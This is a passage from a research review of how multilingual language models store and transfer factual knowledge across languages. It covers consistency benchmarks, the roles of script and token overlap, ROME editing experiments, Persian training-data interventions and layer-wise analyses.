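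Model size matters less after the adjustment. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the transfer score on ECLeKTic rises by 27 points and the HAT score by 16, all of it below 12 billion parameters. The steep early rise in the Qwen 2.5 curve is probably inflated in part for the same reason. Differences between model families are as large as those between sizes, and Bajpai and colleagues suspect that how developers train a model matters more than how many parameters it has.

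Thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, has a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash's HAT score rose from 60.4% without thinking to 81.7% with it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.2% at its minimal thinking setting, 84.0% at low and 84.6% at the default. The weights are the same at every setting, so many of the failures without thinking must be failures to retrieve knowledge the model had learned. About 95% of the reasoning was in English for both source and target questions, and it was 15% to 20% longer for target questions. Bajpai and colleagues looked for cases where the model first translated the whole question into English and found none. The GPT-OSS models also reason before they answer, which may account for part of their lead over Gemma 3.

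A change of script lowered the score only when the task was to recall facts. On ECLeKTic, the average HAT score was 79.1% between languages that share a script and 61.7% between languages that don't. On the mathematics problems the difference was half a point, and on the academic questions pairs with different scripts scored slightly higher. Names are a plausible explanation, since a model has to recognise the name of a person or company in another script before it can recall anything about them.

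### Progress since 2024

The first version of the study, from June 2026, described progress on ECLeKTic as "stalled". The revised version claims clear progress over time in its abstract but still calls progress on ECLeKTic "stalled" in its discussion. Its tables contain support for both descriptions.

Bajpai and colleagues first split the models at a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. The median HAT score on ECLeKTic was 65.2% for the older group and 75.0% for the newer one, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. They also tried a method that can move newer models back into the older group if two straight lines then fit the accuracy figures better. The medians were then 68.3% and 68.7%, so with this method they found no set of newer models that stands apart from the rest. Both methods show clear gains on the reasoning tests. With the simple split, the median rises from 90.7% to 97.6%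 in mathematics and from 73.2% to 88.4% on the academic questions.

The 10-point gain on ECLeKTic may largely reflect which models are in each group. All eight older models have open weights, while eight of the 12 newer ones are versions of Gemini and Claude. The four newer open models, all from the Gemma 4 family, score between 51.8% and 68.6%, no better than the older group. Gains are smaller between similar models from the same developer. Gemma 4 31B is about 5 points ahead of Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 3 Flash is 3 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with overlapping intervals in both cases. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the share of correct answers in target languages rose from 44.5% to 60.5%. Most of that improvement came from answering more questions correctly, and more reliably, in the source language.

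Contamination may also inflate ECLeKTic scores. Google published the questions and all their translations in early 2025, so a newer model's training data may include the answers in 12 languages, and HAT can't distinguish that from transfer. However, contamination doesn't seem to explain the ranking of the top models. Gemini 3 Flash leads, though its knowledge cutoff falls before the questions came out, while Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in the comparison, has a cutoff of January 2026 and scores 73.5%.

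## Script, shared vocabulary and amount of training text as predictors of agreement

A model's answers agree far more between some pairs of languages than others. In BLOOM-3b, one of the models Qi and colleagues tested, English had a RankC of 52% with Spanish but only 24% with Greek. Several differences between Spanish and Greek could explain the gap.

Related languages have many words in common, which may help a model treat their sentences alike. Texts in neighbouring languages may contain the same facts even if the languages are not closely related, because their speakers write about the same people and events. Similar grammar could help a model process a question in the same way in both languages. A common script allows names to be spelled with the same tokens in two languages, which raises their subword overlap.

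The amount of training text could matter both for a language as a whole and for individual facts. A model trained on little Greek text may process Greek questions poorly on any topic. Even a large amount of Greek training text may not include the fact in question. If a fact appears often in both languages, the model can learn it from each one without cross-lingual transfer.

### Correlations across language pairs

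Qi and colleagues took similarity scores from lang2vec, a library of linguistic data, and computed how strongly each kind of similarity correlates with RankC. German and Polish, for example, have a geographical similarity of 1, because their speakers live in neighbouring regions, but a genetic similarity (closeness in the language family tree) of only 0.14.

For subword overlap, they took the same sentences in two languages, split them with the model's own tokenizer and listed the distinct tokens in each language, V and V′:

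overlap = |V ∩ V′| / |V ∪ V′|

If one list has 6,000 tokens, the other has 5,000, and 1,000 appear in both, the overlap is 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1. The table gives the correlations with RankC across the 1,378 language pairs in BMLAMA-53.

| Similarity between the two languages | BLOOM-3b | mT5-large | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword overlap in the BMLAMA questions | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
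| Subword overlap in other text (Flores) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Genetic | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Geographical | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Syntactic | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Phonological | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Based on squared correlations, vocabulary overlap in the questions accounts for about half the variation in consistency across language pairs, compared with 8% to 16% for genetic similarity and 2% to 5% for syntax. The p-values for overlap are tiny, but they were calculated as if the pairs were independent, even though each language appears in 52 of them.

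Qi and colleagues infer that facts may spread between languages "in a rather shallow way", through word pieces that both languages use. Their example is Russian and Ukrainian, the most consistent pair in BLOOM-3b, with an overall overlap of 0.76. When asked where David Cameron worked, the model correctly chose London in Russian but chose Moscow in Ukrainian. They think the fact did not transfer because the two versions of the question shared too few tokens, with an overlap of only 0.17. Even Cameron's first name is spelled differently (Дэвид in Russian, Девід in Ukrainian). A single question is weak support for this explanation, since the model may have been unsure of the answer in both languages.

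A more general objection is that overlap is correlated with other possible causes of agreement. Languages with different scripts share few tokens, so script may explain part of the correlation between overlap and agreement. Languages with the same script also borrow names unchanged. "Microsoft" adds to the overlap between English and Turkish and also makes agreement easier, because the model can produce the same tokens in both. Finally, languages with a lot of common vocabulary may share more source texts, for example when Wikipedia editors translate articles from one into the other. The model's answers would then agree because its training data contained the fact in both languages.

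The names in the questions probably don't explain most of the correlation, because it is only slightly lower on Flores, which consists of general sentences unrelated to the benchmark. Script and shared sources could still explain most of it.

### How often the model has read the fact

Testing the role of shared sources requires access to the training text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, used OLMo-7B, a mainly English model. Its developers published its training corpus and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested about 120 checkpoints on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. To estimate a fact's frequency in a language, they counted the documents that contain both names in the fact, such as "France" and "Paris".

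At the last checkpoint, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. Individual facts were harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the best frequency cut-off, predicting that the model would recall every fact above it and none below. The rule's accuracy ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek. They describe this as much better than random guessing, but always predicting failure also does well when a model fails on most facts.

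The model also recalled many facts below the cut-off: 209 in Arabic and 384 in Catalan, but only 7 in English. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English. Many are about continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so some are probably lucky guesses. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, accuracy on these facts passed 60% within the first 20,000 of 400,000 training steps and then levelled off or rose slowly. In Spanish it rose more gradually and for longer. Transfer also seems to depend on how often a subject appears in English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* reports that transfer to Persian was close to chance level for facts about subjects that were rare in English.

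Script mattered more than language family in OLMo's overall progress. OLMo stopped improving early in Greek, which is distantly related to English, but kept improving in Turkish, which is unrelated but uses the Latin alphabet. Frequency was also a poorer predictor in the Latin-script languages other than English. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign of transfer, but it could partly be a counting problem, because names like "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so the count for one language includes documents in the other. They report that this overlap doesn't undermine their findings, but say that establishing causes would require changing the training corpus.

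Resource level is easier to isolate among languages that share a script, and a common alphabet doesn't make up for a lack of training text. In the quiz benchmark of Mosolova and Seddah, Velvet-14B scored 51% to 57% in the five languages its developers trained it on and 43% in Dutch, the one they left out. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that Dutch was highly consistent with English, French and Spanish in mT5 and XLM-RoBERTa but not in BLOOM-3b, whose training corpus contained no Dutch.

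### Testing script alongside the other predictors

In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used a single regression to predict whether five open-weight reasoning models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, answered ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo questions correctly. The predictors were the model, the fact's source language, the model's reading-comprehension score in the question's language, and whether the source and question languages were the same, belonged to the same family or used the same script.

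With the other factors held fixed, a shared script was associated with a higher chance of a correct answer, by 12.1 points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 points on MultiLoKo. Ten extra points on the reading test were associated with nine or ten more points of accuracy. Neither a shared language family nor asking in the source language made a significant further difference. Small effects of these two factors may have gone undetected because both overlap with script. A question in the source language, for example, always has a matching script.

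The reading score is the regression's closest proxy for resource level. It doesn't capture how often each fact appeared in the training text, so part of the script effect could come from facts that also appeared in other languages with the same script. Translating a question into a different script may also make it less clear, because translation can obscure a rare name, as it did with Preconsa.

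Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether names cause part of the problem by starting the model's reasoning with the key name in its original spelling. Across three models, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on the rest, compared with a similar opening that left out the name. For Qwen3-235B, the gap between the two groups of questions shrank from 6.6 points to 4.1. Recognising names therefore accounts for part of the script effect.

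### Experiments that change the tokens

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, controlled both the tokens and the number of times a model read each fact. They trained bilingual models from scratch and added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted a regression for accuracy in language A:

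accuracy = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model was trained on the fact in languages A and B. The ratio β_B / β_A measures how much training on the fact in B helps, compared with training on it in A. At 100% the two are equally useful, and at 0% training on the fact in B doesn't help at all. The table gives the average of the two directions for models with 360 million parameters. Gaber and colleagues treat small negative values as noise.

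| Languages in training | Value of reading a fact in the other language |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% |
| English and a copy of English, no shared tokens | −2.6% |
| The same, sharing the most frequent 0.5% of tokens | 43.1% |
| The same, sharing the most frequent 2% | 59.9% |
| The same, sharing 64% | 89.0% |
| English and Arabic spelled in Latin letters | −0.3% |
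| English and Arabic, each word replaced by an unrelated English word | 3.0% |
| English and Arabic, each word replaced by its English translation | 12.6% |
| English and Russian, each word replaced by its English translation | 23.3% |

The copy of English gives every token a second ID number, so the original and the copy have the same grammar, word meanings and division into tokens but share no tokens. Facts did not transfer between them at all, even in a model with 7 billion parameters, so similar grammar is not enough for transfer.

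Sharing a few very common tokens helped a great deal, and their frequency mattered as well as their number. In two runs where the copies shared 8% of the vocabulary, the score was 66.9% when the shared tokens made up 69% of the text and 51.7% when they made up 47%.

Shared tokens also need similar meanings for facts to transfer between languages. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave it tokens in common with English but produced no transfer. Replacing each Arabic word with its English translation, while keeping Arabic grammar and word order, raised the benefit of reading a fact in the other language to about an eighth of the benefit of reading it in the same language. Gaber and colleagues suspect that flaws in their word mapping and the remaining differences between the languages explain the rest of the gap.

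Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, also found that the meaning of shared tokens matters, though they tested language understanding rather than factual recall. They trained 24 small bilingual models, changing only which tokens the two languages shared, and then taught them a task in English. The model that kept all the naturally shared tokens scored 61% on three-option inference questions in Arabic, as did the model that kept only the half with the most similar meanings. Keeping only the half with the least similar meanings gave 49%, and sharing no tokens gave 33%, which is chance.

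Transliteration, or rewriting text in another script, is a popular remedy for poor transfer. A common script increases the number of words two languages share, according to *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of the method. Gaber and colleagues say this should help mainly related languages, where words that look alike often mean the same thing. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) found that transliteration did not improve consistency.

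Qi and colleagues suggested that larger vocabularies might reduce consistency because languages would share fewer tokens. Ai, Ihsani and Kan also tested this idea, comparing XLM-R, which has about 250,000 tokens, with XLM-V, a similar model with about 900,000. XLM-V was slightly more consistent. This counts against the view that more overlap is always better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, because a larger vocabulary also adds weights to the model. The larger vocabulary may also remove mainly short fragments that mean different things in different languages, which would fit the finding that meaning matters.

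### Which predictors hold up, and in which models

Two factors predict agreement in experiments that hold the others fixed: how often the model has read the fact in the language of the question, and whether the two languages share tokens with similar meanings. Script also predicts agreement in the regression by Bandarkar and colleagues, but they did not include subword overlap, so script may matter mainly because it determines which tokens two languages can share. Language family had no detectable effect once the regression included script. None of these experiments varied geography or resource level alone.

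For frontier models, the evidence that a shared script helps is only correlational. The transfer scores of Goldman and colleagues and the adjusted scores of Bajpai and colleagues both show an advantage for languages that share a script. The largest model in the controlled experiments has 7 billion parameters. At that size, replacing Arabic words with English ones only about doubled the benefit of training on a fact in the other language, from 5.9% to 12.5%, compared with a fourteenfold increase in the smaller model. Gaber and colleagues also never trained their English–Arabic models on the same document in both languages, whereas ordinary web text contains many translations that could help a large model connect the two languages.

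People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic, so researchers could measure the effect of script within one language by asking a frontier model the same closed-book questions in both. This test doesn't require retraining the model with a different tokenizer, which researchers can't do with commercial models. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian to compare the internal features of Gemma 3 models, because the tokenizer produces entirely different tokens for the two versions of a sentence.

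## What happens in other languages when a fact is taught in one

A model that gives matching answers in two languages may store the fact once for both (shared storage) or once in each (separate storage). Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the model. Adding or altering the fact about Tobias Meister in German should also change the Hindi answer if storage is shared, but not if it is separate.

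Researchers have run this test by editing a trained model's weights and by controlling a model's training text. With either method, a change that spreads to a second language is stronger evidence about how the model stores facts than one that doesn't. The Hindi answer can stay the same for other reasons, such as the model being unable to spell the new name in Devanagari.

### Editing a fact in English

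The best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix W in the middle of the network and treats it as a lookup table. When the model reads "Steve Jobs", the matrix receives a vector k, the key, and returns a vector Wk that carries information about Jobs. To make the model say that Jobs worked for Microsoft, ROME searches for a vector v that leads to this answer, then changes the matrix so that k returns v. In simplified form, the new matrix is

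W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = v, as intended. The name comes from the added term, a product of two vectors, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. The formula also shows what happens in other languages. If the Greek version of the question produces the key g, the output for Greek changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀg) / (kᵀk)

The edit therefore affects recall in Greek only to the extent that the Greek key points in the same direction as the English one. ROME's full formula adds a correction that protects unrelated facts, but the effect on Greek still depends on how similar the two keys are.

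In an early case study, Qi and colleagues used ROME to insert six false facts into BLOOM-3b in English. They compared the model's raw scores for the true and false answers before and after the edit, in English and four other languages. For three of the facts, the table shows the false answer's share of the two scores, which is not a probability.

| Language | RankC with English | Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft | Adobe created IBM Connections | Samsung made Sandy Bridge |
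|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.05 → 0.81 | 0.07 → 0.63 | 0.01 → 0.60 |
| Spanish | 52% | 0.07 → 0.88 | 0.04 → 0.64 | 0.02 → 0.78 |
| Vietnamese | 49% | 0.01 → 0.76 | 0.04 → 0.69 | 0.01 → 0.91 |
| Hungarian | 26% | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.01 → 0.15 | 0.07 → 0.40 |
| Greek | 24% | 0.01 → 0.09 | 0.01 → 0.32 | 0.07 → 0.45 |

In Spanish and Vietnamese, which already agreed well with English, the edit made the false answer rank above the true one. In Hungarian and Greek the true answer still ranked higher, though the edit had some effect. The other three facts followed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues chose facts whose names consist of the same tokens in all five languages, so identical names are not enough for an edit to transfer between languages.

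Six facts in one small model are weak evidence. BLOOM's developers also did not plan to train it on Hungarian or Greek, so it may have been poor at processing questions in those languages.

### Agreement without shared storage

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) used such edits as a systematic measure in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*. Their dataset, CLIKE, has about 35,000 Wikidata facts in 13 languages, covering 14 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author. Each kind has three wordings per language, such as "Bach was born in the city of" and "The birth city of Bach is". Gemini and Claude drafted the sentences, and translators or native speakers corrected them.

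They tested models with 7 billion parameters, including BLOOM, Qwen, Llama 2 and Mistral. For each pair of languages they computed two fractions:

consistency (A → B) = facts known in both A and B / facts known in A

sharing (A → B) = edits that take effect in both A and B / edits that take effect in A

To measure how much knowledge languages share, researchers chose 500 facts that the model knew in language A and edited the model to give a false answer of the same kind for each, such as a different city. An edit counted as taking effect in language B if the model then gave the same false answer there, spelled as it is in language B.

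Consistency was higher than sharing in every model. BLOOM had the highest averages between languages with different scripts, at 36% for consistency and 8.4% for sharing. Most of the models often recalled the same facts in Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, but few edits carried over from one of these languages to another. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian were more consistent with the Latin-script languages than with one another, but edits spread more easily among the three than between them and the Latin-script languages.

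Such agreement can come from famous facts that the model learned separately in each language. If a model answers few factual questions correctly in Japanese or Arabic, those it gets right are probably about well-known facts that appear in text in both languages, so consistency is high even if no knowledge transfers between them.

Edits spread most between languages that share a script. In Mistral, an average of 37.6% of edits carried over between such languages, even though its developers designed it mainly for English. Further training on a second language only slightly increased the spread between scripts. In a version of Mistral with additional Hebrew training, 10% of successful Hebrew edits reached English and 6% of English edits reached Hebrew, up from about 2% or less.

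Separate storage also means that models can't recall in one language much of what they know in another. Four of the models knew, on average, 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% across all 13. If all facts were shared between languages, accuracy in the best language could therefore rise by about half. The 2024 abstract of *Beneath the surface of consistency* gives a possible increase of up to 150%, and a later version (Ifergan, Choshen and Abend, 2025) repeats this. The percentages above don't support that figure, and the body of the 2024 version gives 53%.

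### Does an edit change the stored fact?

The main objection to this method is that an edit may not alter the place where the model stored the original fact. ROME finds a change sufficient to alter the answer. That change could create a new association that overrides the old one for English questions, while the original remains intact and shared by every language. A failed transfer would then reflect how the edit works more than how the model stored the fact. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that changes made by other methods might spread differently.

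They partly address the problem by comparing three methods: ROME, a related method called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of the middle layers on the false statement. The three methods' results had a correlation of 0.87. The table shows how often English edits to Mistral produced the false answer when the question used any of the three wordings.

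| Language of the question | ROME (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66 | 30 |
| French | 42 | 15 |
| Russian | 10 | 4 |
| Chinese | 1 | 1 |

The English row is the right baseline for the other languages. ROME succeeded only 66% of the time in English, the language of the edit, so it can't have replaced a single stored fact that every English wording relies on. Relative to that baseline, the edit was about two thirds as effective in French and about 15% as effective in Russian, and it had almost no effect in Chinese.

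Spelling may explain part of the difference between scripts. An English edit trains the model to produce the tokens of "Leipzig", but a Chinese answer needs 莱比锡. If the edit stopped the model from giving the old city in Chinese but didn't make it give the new one, the measure would record no sharing. Edits to birth and death years spread well between languages, while edits to the names of authors and film directors did not. This fits the spelling explanation, because a year usually has the same digits in every language. Edits also spread better for facts with few possible answers, such as continents, though some of that may be due to chance.

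More recently, *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports the same failure with current editing methods on models including Llama-3 and Qwen2. The direction in which an edit moves the model for one language is nearly orthogonal to the direction for the other, so in terms of the ROME formula, the two languages need nearly unrelated changes. Mixing both languages in the edit works better. The near-orthogonality explains why edits don't spread, but it describes the edits and doesn't show where pretraining put the original facts.

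### Keeping facts out of the Persian training text

Training experiments avoid this objection because the model stores the facts itself. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* describes the most careful such experiment on real facts. The researchers started with a 572-million-parameter English model trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code. They trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to help it retain what it had already learned.

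The SIFT dataset has 500 facts of 20 kinds. The researchers reasoned that the model could answer a Persian question correctly by transferring the fact from English, learning it from Persian text, or guessing from superficial clues. To measure transfer, they had to prevent the other two.

To keep the model from learning facts from Persian text, researchers deleted every sentence that contained any Persian spelling of a fact's subject, which was 8.5% of the corpus. For the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, for example, the model never saw Einstein's Persian name during training. Sentences that spelled a name in Latin letters may have remained.

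Each question has four plausible wrong answers to reduce guessing. A model could pick Shiraz over Berlin and Tokyo just because a person's name sounds Iranian, so the hard version of the test offers other Iranian cities. For capitals, the wrong answers include the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. The model's answer is the candidate with the highest average probability across five sentences written by a Persian speaker.

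The table gives accuracy in Persian when the wrong options are hard to rule out, for several versions of the Persian text. A fact counts as known in English if the model picked the right answer in English.

| Persian training text | All facts (%) | Known in English (%) | Not known in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full corpus | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Random sentences removed, all facts kept | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
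| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Those sentences replaced with neutral ones | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

When only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer were deleted, the model still gave the right answer for 30.1% of the facts it got wrong in English, probably because neighbouring sentences held the information. For example, one sentence may name Einstein and the next may say that he died in Princeton. Deleting every sentence about the subject lowered this figure to 24.4%, about the same as for the model with no Persian training.

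The fall in accuracy wasn't simply due to having less text. Accuracy didn't fall when nearly as much text was removed at random and every sentence about the SIFT facts was kept.

The replacement condition tested whether seeing a name in Persian would help the model connect it to English knowledge. It used neutral sentences that contained the name but no information about the fact. Accuracy was 4.4 points lower than with deletion, perhaps because the repetitive sentences gave the model a shallow Persian representation of each person. In a question-and-answer format, however, accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with deletion, so the effect of replacement remains unclear.

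### How much of the score is transfer?

Before any Persian training, the English model scored 26.0% in Persian, and 27.5% on the facts it knew in English. The 20% expected from random guessing among five options is therefore too low a baseline. The score of 39.9% after Persian training is about 12 points above the 27.5% baseline.

Facts that a model knows in English may also be easier to guess in Persian, but this is unlikely to fully explain the 15.5-point difference between the two scores after Persian training. If it did, the model without Persian training should also have done much better on those facts, and its two scores differ by only 3.4 points. After Persian training, the model gave 103 correct answers out of 258 and 59 out of 242, so the 15.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points.

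A rough calculation turns the score into a rate of transfer. Suppose that a share q of the facts known in English transfers and that the model guesses the rest with a success rate of 27.5%. Then

0.399 = q + (1 − q) × 0.275, so q ≈ 0.17

By this estimate, about one fact in six transferred to Persian. The true rate could be higher, because the facts counted as known in English include lucky guesses, and a fact the model never learned can't transfer. A model trained only on Persian picked the right English answer 32.8% of the time. If the bilingual model's guesses in English were right equally often, nearly half of its 258 "known" facts were lucky guesses, and about a third of the rest transferred, which is still a minority.

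The result also depends on which wrong answers the test uses. Picking them at random makes the test easier and raises the 39.9% to 49.9%, which would have made transfer look more common.

The paper also reports a "RankC" score, which rises from 4.4 without Persian training to 14.6 after training with all subject mentions deleted. It describes this score as a Spearman rank correlation, which averages zero for two random rankings. The original RankC would average about 31% by chance with five candidates, so the two scores aren't comparable.

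### Facts that appear often in English

Transfer to Persian depended strongly on how often the subject appeared in the English training text. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, accuracy on the facts known in English was close to the floor. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it was between 46% and 51%. Even for subjects with 1 million to 10 million mentions, the model trained without Persian sentences about them reached only 51%, compared with 82% for the model trained on the full corpus.

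This puts facts about the Persian-speaking world at a disadvantage. SIFT has 386 general facts, about subjects known around the world, and 114 Persian-related ones. The two groups of subjects are about equally common in the Persian corpus, but in the English corpus the median general subject has 196,000 mentions and the median Persian-related one has 284. Accuracy on the facts known in English was 41.5% for general facts and 25.0% for Persian-related ones, the latter no better than before Persian training.

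The second figure is based on only 24 facts, the 21.1% of Persian-related facts that the model knew in English. It got six of them right in Persian. This is too little data to tell whether there was no transfer or a rate as high as that of the general facts. There is stronger evidence that the model had learned few of the Persian-related facts in English, so it had little to transfer.

The largest model in this experiment is far smaller than a current chatbot, and Persian shares almost no tokens with English. The researchers say that transfer might be higher for languages in the Latin script, and that only tests on larger models can show whether the rate stays low as size increases.

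### Teaching larger models new facts

Only the major developers can repeat this experiment on a frontier model, but other researchers can teach a finished model new facts. An early study, *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), reports what it calls a crosslingual knowledge barrier for both general knowledge from pretraining and specialised knowledge added by fine-tuning.

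One test of general knowledge uses multiple-choice questions that mix languages, so a model can't rely on having learned a fact separately in each language. If the question is in English and the right option is in another language, the model has to connect the two. Models did worse on mixed questions than on English ones, especially when only the right option was in another language or when languages were mixed throughout. The format may cause some of this drop, since mixed-language questions are rare in ordinary text and a model may avoid an option because it looks out of place.

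Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, used invented facts, which a model can't have learned before. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions and short answers about a fictional future, such as how people track their health in 2048 (by "genetic analytics"). Google Translate turned them into 16 other languages. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on the facts in one language and asked the models reworded questions in all 17.

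After learning the facts in English, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of the English questions correctly but only 19% of the Zulu ones. The model's poor Zulu is unlikely to be the only reason, because when the researchers taught the facts directly in low-resource languages, a group that includes Zulu, accuracy in the language of training levelled off at around 80%. Reaching 80% took eight passes through the data in these languages, compared with three in high-resource languages.

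New facts spread most easily among related languages such as Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, and more easily to high-resource languages than to low-resource ones. Models were more accurate when the facts were in the prompt than when they were in the weights, which agrees with the passage experiment by Goldman and colleagues.

They also taught GPT-4o-mini one answer in English and a conflicting one in Turkmen, then asked it the question in a third language. In Danish, 90% of its replies matched the English answer. A fact taught in one language can thus determine the answer in another, but languages differ in how much influence they have.

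These invented facts are probably easier to transfer than most real ones. The researchers asked GPT-4o to avoid uncommon names, so the questions use everyday words that a model can already connect across languages.

### When a model learns one copy instead of two

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained very small models, with about 2 million parameters, on invented biographies to study how shared storage develops. The biographies gave the places and years of people's births and deaths. The two languages were sets of sentence patterns with no words in common, but names, cities and years had the same tokens in both. Most facts appeared in only one language, and up to 30% appeared in both.

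All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. It was high only in models that developed similar internal representations of both languages early in training. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, so a model may share storage between languages for one kind of fact but not another.

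Blum and colleagues attribute the split to how well the language of the training text predicts the answer and how easy that language is to recognise. For example, Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often, so a model can use the language to improve its guesses about where people were born before it has learned any of their birthplaces. If the language is both useful for guessing and easy to recognise, the model starts to treat the two languages separately before it learns the facts.

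They tested both properties by changing the data. Transfer improved when they added facts so that each city appeared equally often in both languages, and worsened when the added facts increased the imbalance. They also had some models read text letter by letter to make the languages harder to tell apart. Transfer was better when both languages used lowercase letters than when one used capitals. More varied sentence patterns also helped, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

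This may explain why script matters so much, because a model can recognise Greek from a single letter. It may also explain why training on some facts in both languages helps, since that would weaken the link between a language and particular answers.

Training on the same text in both languages isn't always enough for facts to transfer. In their experiment with two copies of English that share no tokens, Gaber and colleagues also gave the model identical documents in both copies, except for the invented facts. Those facts still didn't transfer, with a score of −0.1%. In the models of Blum and colleagues, names, cities and years had the same tokens in both languages, which may have helped the models use the duplicated facts to connect the two languages.

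Gaber and colleagues then linked the two copies to varying degrees by making matching tokens share part of their embedding, the vector the model looks up for each token. When the tokens shared 20% of the embedding, training on a fact in one copy helped the other copy 8.6% as much as training on it there directly. When they shared 50%, the figure was 82.7%. It was 78.6% when matching tokens started with identical embeddings that training could then change, so ordinary training weakened the existing connection.

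Frequency may explain why Gaber and colleagues' near-zero result for English and Arabic seems to conflict with the partial transfer from English to Persian in SIFT. Gaber and colleagues showed their models each invented fact at most 1,000 times per language, and in SIFT, facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions barely transferred either. The facts that did transfer to Persian were mostly about subjects mentioned many thousands of times in the model's English training data. Repeating the invented-fact experiment with 100,000 exposures would show whether frequency alone can produce shared storage between languages that have few tokens in common.

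## Where inside the network the answers diverge

Even if a model stores a fact once for all languages, it can fail to give it in one of them. To answer the Pitt question in Japanese, the model has to connect ブラッド・ピット with the actor described in its German training data, retrieve the name of the actor who dubs him in German, and write that name as トビアス・マイスター. A failure at any of these steps can make the Japanese answer differ from the German one.

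The steps happen roughly in this order across the layers, so researchers can look for the layer where right and wrong answers diverge. They mostly use open models with at most 13 billion parameters, because they need to read and change the activations.

### Recognising the subject

Two of the studies use KLAR, a dataset that *Lost in Multilinguality* introduced. It has 2,619 facts of 20 kinds in 17 languages, taken from BMLAMA-17. Many BMLAMA sentences have the answer in the middle, which doesn't suit a model that writes from left to right, so every KLAR prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:". The researchers also dropped kinds of fact with several correct answers, such as which countries share a border. GPT-3.5 wrote and translated the questions. The researchers reviewed the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese versions by hand and relied on back-translation for the rest. About 44% of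 the facts are about official languages or capitals, so results on KLAR reflect knowledge of well-known geography more than knowledge of facts like the one about Meister.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, used KLAR to test whether models recognise the same name in two languages. They gave 12 models three pairs of names, such as フランス and France, and asked them to translate a fourth name. For each of 136 language pairs, they compared translation accuracy with the overlap of correct answers to the factual questions. The correlation was above 0.7 in every model for names that were subjects of the questions and above 0.5 for names that were answers. When a model translated names badly between two languages, its answers in those languages were rarely highly consistent.

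This fits the idea that models lose facts because they don't recognise the subject, but it doesn't prove it, because a model that has read little Hebrew will be bad at both translating Hebrew names and answering Hebrew questions. Liu and colleagues also excluded failures to retrieve a fact, so their study can't show how common those are.

Ai and colleagues isolated the subject by changing nothing else. They took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced "Paris" with its name in another language, and compared the model's ranking of possible next words with its ranking for the all-English sentence. To make this comparison at every layer, they used techniques such as the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate vector:

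p_ℓ = softmax(U h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector at the last position of the prompt after layer ℓ, and U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into a score for each token. The result shows roughly which token the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

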